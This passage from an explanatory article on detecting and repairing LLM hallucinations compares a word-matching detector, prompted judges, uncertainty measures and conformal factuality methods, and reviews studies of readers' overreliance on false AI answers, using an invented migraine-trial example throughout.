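The model learned from RAGTruth's labelled answers and news summaries. The program hid whole phrases during training. For each one, it added two similarity scores, one for the start of the matching source phrase and one for the end, for a maximum of 2. Training pushed the total below 0.8 for hallucinated phrases and above 1.4 for faithful ones.

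The table gives the share of hallucinated characters that the detector found.

| Type | Answers to questions | News summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | 14.0% | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Subtle conflict | No cases | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Evident baseless information | 87.6% | 50.1% | 75.8% |
| Subtle baseless information | 91.2% | 37.7% | 82.9% |

The overall figure for subtle baseless information is high because about 84% of that text comes from answers to questions. In news summaries, the detector missed most of it. Less than half of the text the detector flagged was hallucinated.

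The detector misses contradictions because its score depends on the words around the gap, not on the hidden word. Suppose an answer based on the migraine passage states that 60 adults took part in the trial. The detector hides "60" and finds that "120" in the passage fits the gap well. The high score means only that the passage has a number that fits there, so an answer with "120" would get the same score.

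In a real example, a news article about lethal injections reported that an association of pharmacists opposed laws that would require or prohibit its members' participation, but a summary claimed that the association had "urged" laws prohibiting it. The detector matched "urged" to the right part of the article but gave it a score of 0.787, slightly higher than the 0.782 it gave to a correct "April" in another summary. The detector does catch some contradictions. In an answer about employment law, it gave "twenty or more employees" a low score where the source had "four to fifteen", perhaps because "or more" didn't fit the source's wording.

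Comparing the hidden word with its match would catch a mismatch such as "60" and "120". It would also flag harmless paraphrases, such as "found" for "located", unless the program compared meanings. Overstatements are also a problem, because an answer that drops "may" leaves no word to hide.

A detector like this one would also distort a count of error types. If an answer contained equal amounts of evident conflict and evident baseless information, the detector would flag almost five times as much baseless information as conflict.

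### Errors that a prompted model misses

A language model given written instructions can compare meanings directly. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six sets of human-labelled text into one test with 6,461 examples, including summaries, answers, biographies and translations. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to list every passage in an answer that the evidence didn't support.

It found 7,542 of the 10,066 marked spans (74.9%) if any overlap counts as a find. GPT-5.4 then sorted the 2,524 missed spans into five categories.

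| Category | Share of missed spans | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% | The original label is doubtful, for example because the source supports the text |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% | The answer widens or strengthens what the source establishes |
| Unsupported detail | 11% | The answer adds something concrete, such as calling a restaurant "casual" when that field is empty |
| Misattribution | 7% | The answer attaches information to the wrong source, person or case |
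| Subjective language | 3% | The answer adds praise or atmosphere, such as "cozy" |

On these figures, the model missed about 350 overgeneralisations and 280 unsupported details. This doesn't show that overgeneralisations are harder to find, because the study didn't categorise the spans the model found. It also had no category for plain contradictions, so a wrong number doesn't clearly fit any of its categories.

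The 64% should also be treated with caution, because no person checked GPT-5.4's categories and it may have trouble with the same borderline claims as GPT-5-mini, which is from the same company. GPT-5.4's definition of a labelling error includes "modest inference", so a mild overstatement could easily be categorised as a labelling error. Earlier work on RAGTruth suggests the opposite problem, since reviewers found that the original annotators had marked far too little, but the same labels could have both problems.

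Specialised detectors did well mainly on text like their training data. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on RAGTruth had an F1 score of 0.835 on RAGTruth's news summaries but 0.323 on summaries from FaithBench. GPT-5-mini scored 0.541 on the RAGTruth summaries and 0.387 on the FaithBench ones. A detector's published score is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will do on another kind of document.

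### Measuring the model's uncertainty

Other methods estimate how unsure the model was without using the source. Some use the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Others involve giving the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 such measures on three small models from 2023.

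They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a response with an error gets a higher uncertainty score than one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For RAGTruth, they also scored the measures separately on conflicts and baseless information. The table gives the best result from any measure.

| Model | Conflict | Baseless information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.678 | 0.584 |
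| Llama 2 13B | 0.751 | 0.673 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.724 | 0.684 |

Here conflicts were somewhat easier to detect than added details, the reverse of the result for the word-matching detector. This may be because a source with the right figure gives the model an alternative to the wrong one, which lowers the wrong figure's probability, while the source contains no such alternative to an added detail. The study didn't test this explanation.

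The advantage is small, and picking the best of 45 measures after seeing the results inflates the scores in both columns. The same measures also tended to do well on both types, so there is little to gain from using a different one for each. For Llama 2 13B, the number of tokens in a response alone gave an AUROC of 0.75 for hallucinations of any type, better than every uncertainty measure.

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) classifies wrong answers by whether the model gives the same answer each time and whether it assigns high probability to the words, rather than by how the answers relate to the evidence.

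| Same answer each time? | Probability | Chauhan's name | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | High | Drift | Repeated questions or a separate AI judge |
| No | Low | Confabulation | Repeated questions, word probabilities or a judge |
| Yes | Low | Knotted | Word probabilities or a judge |
| Yes | High | Entrenched | Only a judge with independent training |

An invented figure of 38% could fall into any row. If the model always gives that figure with high probability, neither asking again nor checking its probabilities will reveal the error.

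Chauhan tested the scheme on short factual answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. As predicted, wrong answers about obscure subjects were most often confabulations (38% to 50%). When given 500 questions that have no answer, the models confidently fabricated answers to at least 88% of them, and each method's best scores were close to chance. For GPT-4o, 13 of 15 measures did worse than chance. The judges had no documents to check against, so they could lack the same knowledge as the model. Chauhan recommends that systems identify and decline unanswerable questions before any scoring.

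Uncertainty is also the wrong measure for checking whether the passage supports a claim. A model that has correctly memorized the 38% from the full trial report will reproduce it with low uncertainty, so an uncertainty measure should pass the figure even though it is missing from the passage.

### What readers notice

People often accept a false answer when checking it takes effort. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people nine questions each about short news and history videos. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds, then gave plausible false answers in the third without warning.

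In that round, participants who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video got only about 20% of their answers right, 29 to 32 percentage points below people who hadn't watched it either but had no assistant. Among those who had watched it, the gap was 5 to 9 points. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in every condition. A minority did become suspicious. With the false assistant, people asked the AI and then watched the relevant part for 15.7% of answers on the shorter videos, up from 7.9%, and for 13.8% on the longer ones, up from 9.9%.

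Participants chose whether to watch the videos, so those who watched may have been more careful people. The experiment also didn't compare kinds of error. Each question had its answer in one of the videos, so the false answers would nearly all have been contradictions. Participants could catch these by watching the right few seconds, whereas no such moment would expose an invented detail.

Showing sources may help less than hoped. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)*, explanations and links to evidence can reduce overreliance, but few people inspect the evidence. Møller and colleagues cite a study in which links and citations raised trust in AI search even when they were wrong or invented. A real link beside an unsupported figure could therefore make the figure more convincing.

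*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that AI help improved people's fact-checking, except when the model was convincingly wrong, which made their judgements worse. In the paper's own study, 193 people rated AI answers from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy and 0.18 for how well people could verify the sources. Nobody checked whether the answers were true, so these ratings measure only people's impressions.

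Invented details are likely to be convincing, because adding a detail can make a claim seem more probable even though it can't make it more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% of respondents chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

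Professional forecasters also judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that Soviet forces would invade Poland and the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, because the invasion gave a reason for the suspension.

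It is less clear whether a bare number has this effect. "Migraine days fell by 38%" is more precise than "migraine days fell", but it doesn't explain why they fell. "The drug calmed overactive nerves, so migraine days fell" is closer to the forecasters' story.

Experiments have found that people accept false AI answers, that their confidence barely changes, and that some kinds of detail make an event seem more likely. None of these experiments tested whether readers catch contradictions more easily than invented details or overstatements, so that claim rests only on argument. Testing it would require giving readers the same source and answer with one kind of error at a time, and counting how many errors they find.

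### Correct, source, delete or weaken

Each kind of error has its own repair. The next table again uses the migraine passage as the evidence for its invented claims. That passage describes a trial of 120 adults in which researchers found that the drug "may reduce migraine days".

| Claim | Error | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 adults took part | Contradiction | Correct it from the passage | 120 adults took part |
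| Migraine days fell by 38% | Unverifiable specific | Find a source for the figure | Migraine days fell by 38%, according to the full trial report |
| Migraine days fell by 38% | Unverifiable specific, no source found | Delete the figure, then check the rest | The drug may reduce migraine days |
| The drug reduces migraine days in all patients | Overstatement | Weaken it | The drug may reduce migraine days |

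The third row needs two steps, because a program that only deleted "by 38%" would replace an invented number with an overstatement.

One sentence can contain all three types of error: "In a trial of 60 adults, the drug reduced migraine days by 38% in all patients." A repair based only on the source passage reads, "In a trial of 120 adults, researchers found that the drug may reduce migraine days."

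Mislabeling an error leads to the wrong repair. In the YouTube audit, one judge labeled the autism claim "unverifiable". Someone who trusted that label would delete the claim's figure of 14% instead of correcting it to 19%, the figure given in the video.

Even the right type of repair can make an answer worse. Correcting an answer to match its source introduces an error if the source is wrong, as with the text that misdated Google's founding. When sources disagree, attributing the figure is safer than silently replacing it. Deleting unsupported details can also remove true ones. In the financial analyses described earlier, a large share of the unsupported claims were true. Weakening claims can go too far, because an answer with "may" in every sentence would pass most checks but tell the reader very little.

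Repairing overstatements requires specific instructions. In one study of summaries, a general request for accuracy made overstatements more common, while in another study, telling a model to match each claim's strength to the evidence reduced them.

### Backing off until the answer is safe enough

A system can also make an answer less specific until it reaches a chosen level of reliability. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto developed this approach in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from examples with known answers.

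Suppose a developer wants at least 80% of answers to contain no false claims. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect answers to 49 questions, split them into claims and have people mark each claim as correct or wrong.
2. Give every claim a confidence score between 0 and 1, for example from how often the model repeats it.
3. For each answer, record the highest score of any wrong claim, or 0 if there are none. Keeping only claims with higher scores would make that answer fully correct.
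4. Sort the 49 recorded scores from lowest to highest and take the 40th as the cut-off.
5. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above the cut-off.

In general, with n checked answers and an accepted failure rate of α, the cut-off is the recorded score at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 49 and α = 0.2, k is 40. If the new question is like the old ones, the highest score of a wrong claim in its answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 50 places among the recorded scores. It therefore has at least a 40 in 50 chance of being no higher than the cut-off, in which case the procedure removes every wrong claim.

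The guarantee covers whole answers, so it is stricter than an average of 80% correct claims, though an empty answer always passes. It holds only on average across questions, so answers on one subject could do much worse. It also depends on what the people in step 1 counted as correct. If they accepted any true claim, the procedure limits false claims but not unsupported ones.

The procedure can remove true claims, such as "the trial lasted twelve weeks" if it scores 0.74 and the cut-off is 0.8. On biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems, Mohri and Hashimoto could guarantee 80% to 90% correctness while keeping most of the original output. To reduce the loss, *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, also from 2024, by John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, introduces a version that lowers the promised level of reliability for an answer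 when keeping the usual level would mean removing too much of the answer.

Rewriting a claim can preserve more than deleting it. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, from 2025, Zhengping Jiang, Anqi Liu and Benjamin Van Durme use the same kind of guarantee to decide how imprecise a claim should be. The invented figure could pass through several stages:

- Migraine days fell by 38%
- Migraine days fell by between 30% and 45%
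- Migraine days fell
- Migraine days may have fallen

Each version is at least as likely to be true as the one before it, but the first step, from the exact figure to the range, loses information. If every whole percentage from 1 to 100 seemed equally likely beforehand, the exact figure would narrow 100 possibilities to one, while the range would leave 16. The exact figure would therefore carry log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits of information, and the range log₂(100/16) ≈ 2.6 bits.

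Weakening the claim is a good repair for added details and overstatements, because the evidence often supports a weaker version. It is a poor repair for contradictions, because it leaves out the correct information. If a claim says "60 adults took part" and the passage gives a different number, "some adults took part" is safer, but the reader should be given the number in the passage.

### Whether one rate should weight the kinds differently

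Most studies report a single hallucination rate in which every error counts equally. A weighted rate would multiply each count by a number reflecting how serious that kind of error is:

rate = (w₁ × contradictions + w₂ × unverifiable specifics + w₃ × overstatements) / claims

The choice of weights can reverse a comparison. Here are two invented systems, each with 1,000 claims.

| | System A | System B |
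|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 10 | 30 |
| Unverifiable specifics | 60 | 10 |
| Overstatements | 10 | 30 |
| Rate with equal weights | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Rate with weights of 3, 1 and 2 | 11.0% | 16.0% |

The argument for weighting errors is that their consequences differ. A claim that contradicts a correct source is false, while an unverifiable detail may be true. A hospital might also care more about overstated benefits than about an invented trial date.

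But harm varies at least as much within each type of error as between types. An invented dose is more dangerous than an invented date, and misstating the number of patients may matter less than naming the wrong side of the body. Müller and colleagues add that harm depends on the reader. Someone may discount a hedged addition but act on a confident one, even though both get the same label. Clinicians who rated whether each hallucination could affect a patient's treatment measured harm more directly than any weights assigned by error type could.

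Weights also depend on labels that judges assign inconsistently. In the YouTube audit, overstatements account for most of the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 on General claims, so the weight given to overstatements would largely determine how far apart the two judges appeared.

Even when every kind of error has equal weight, the total score undercounts the kinds the detector often misses. Reporting a separate count for each kind, along with the detector's recall for it, would let a hospital and a newspaper weight the same results differently.
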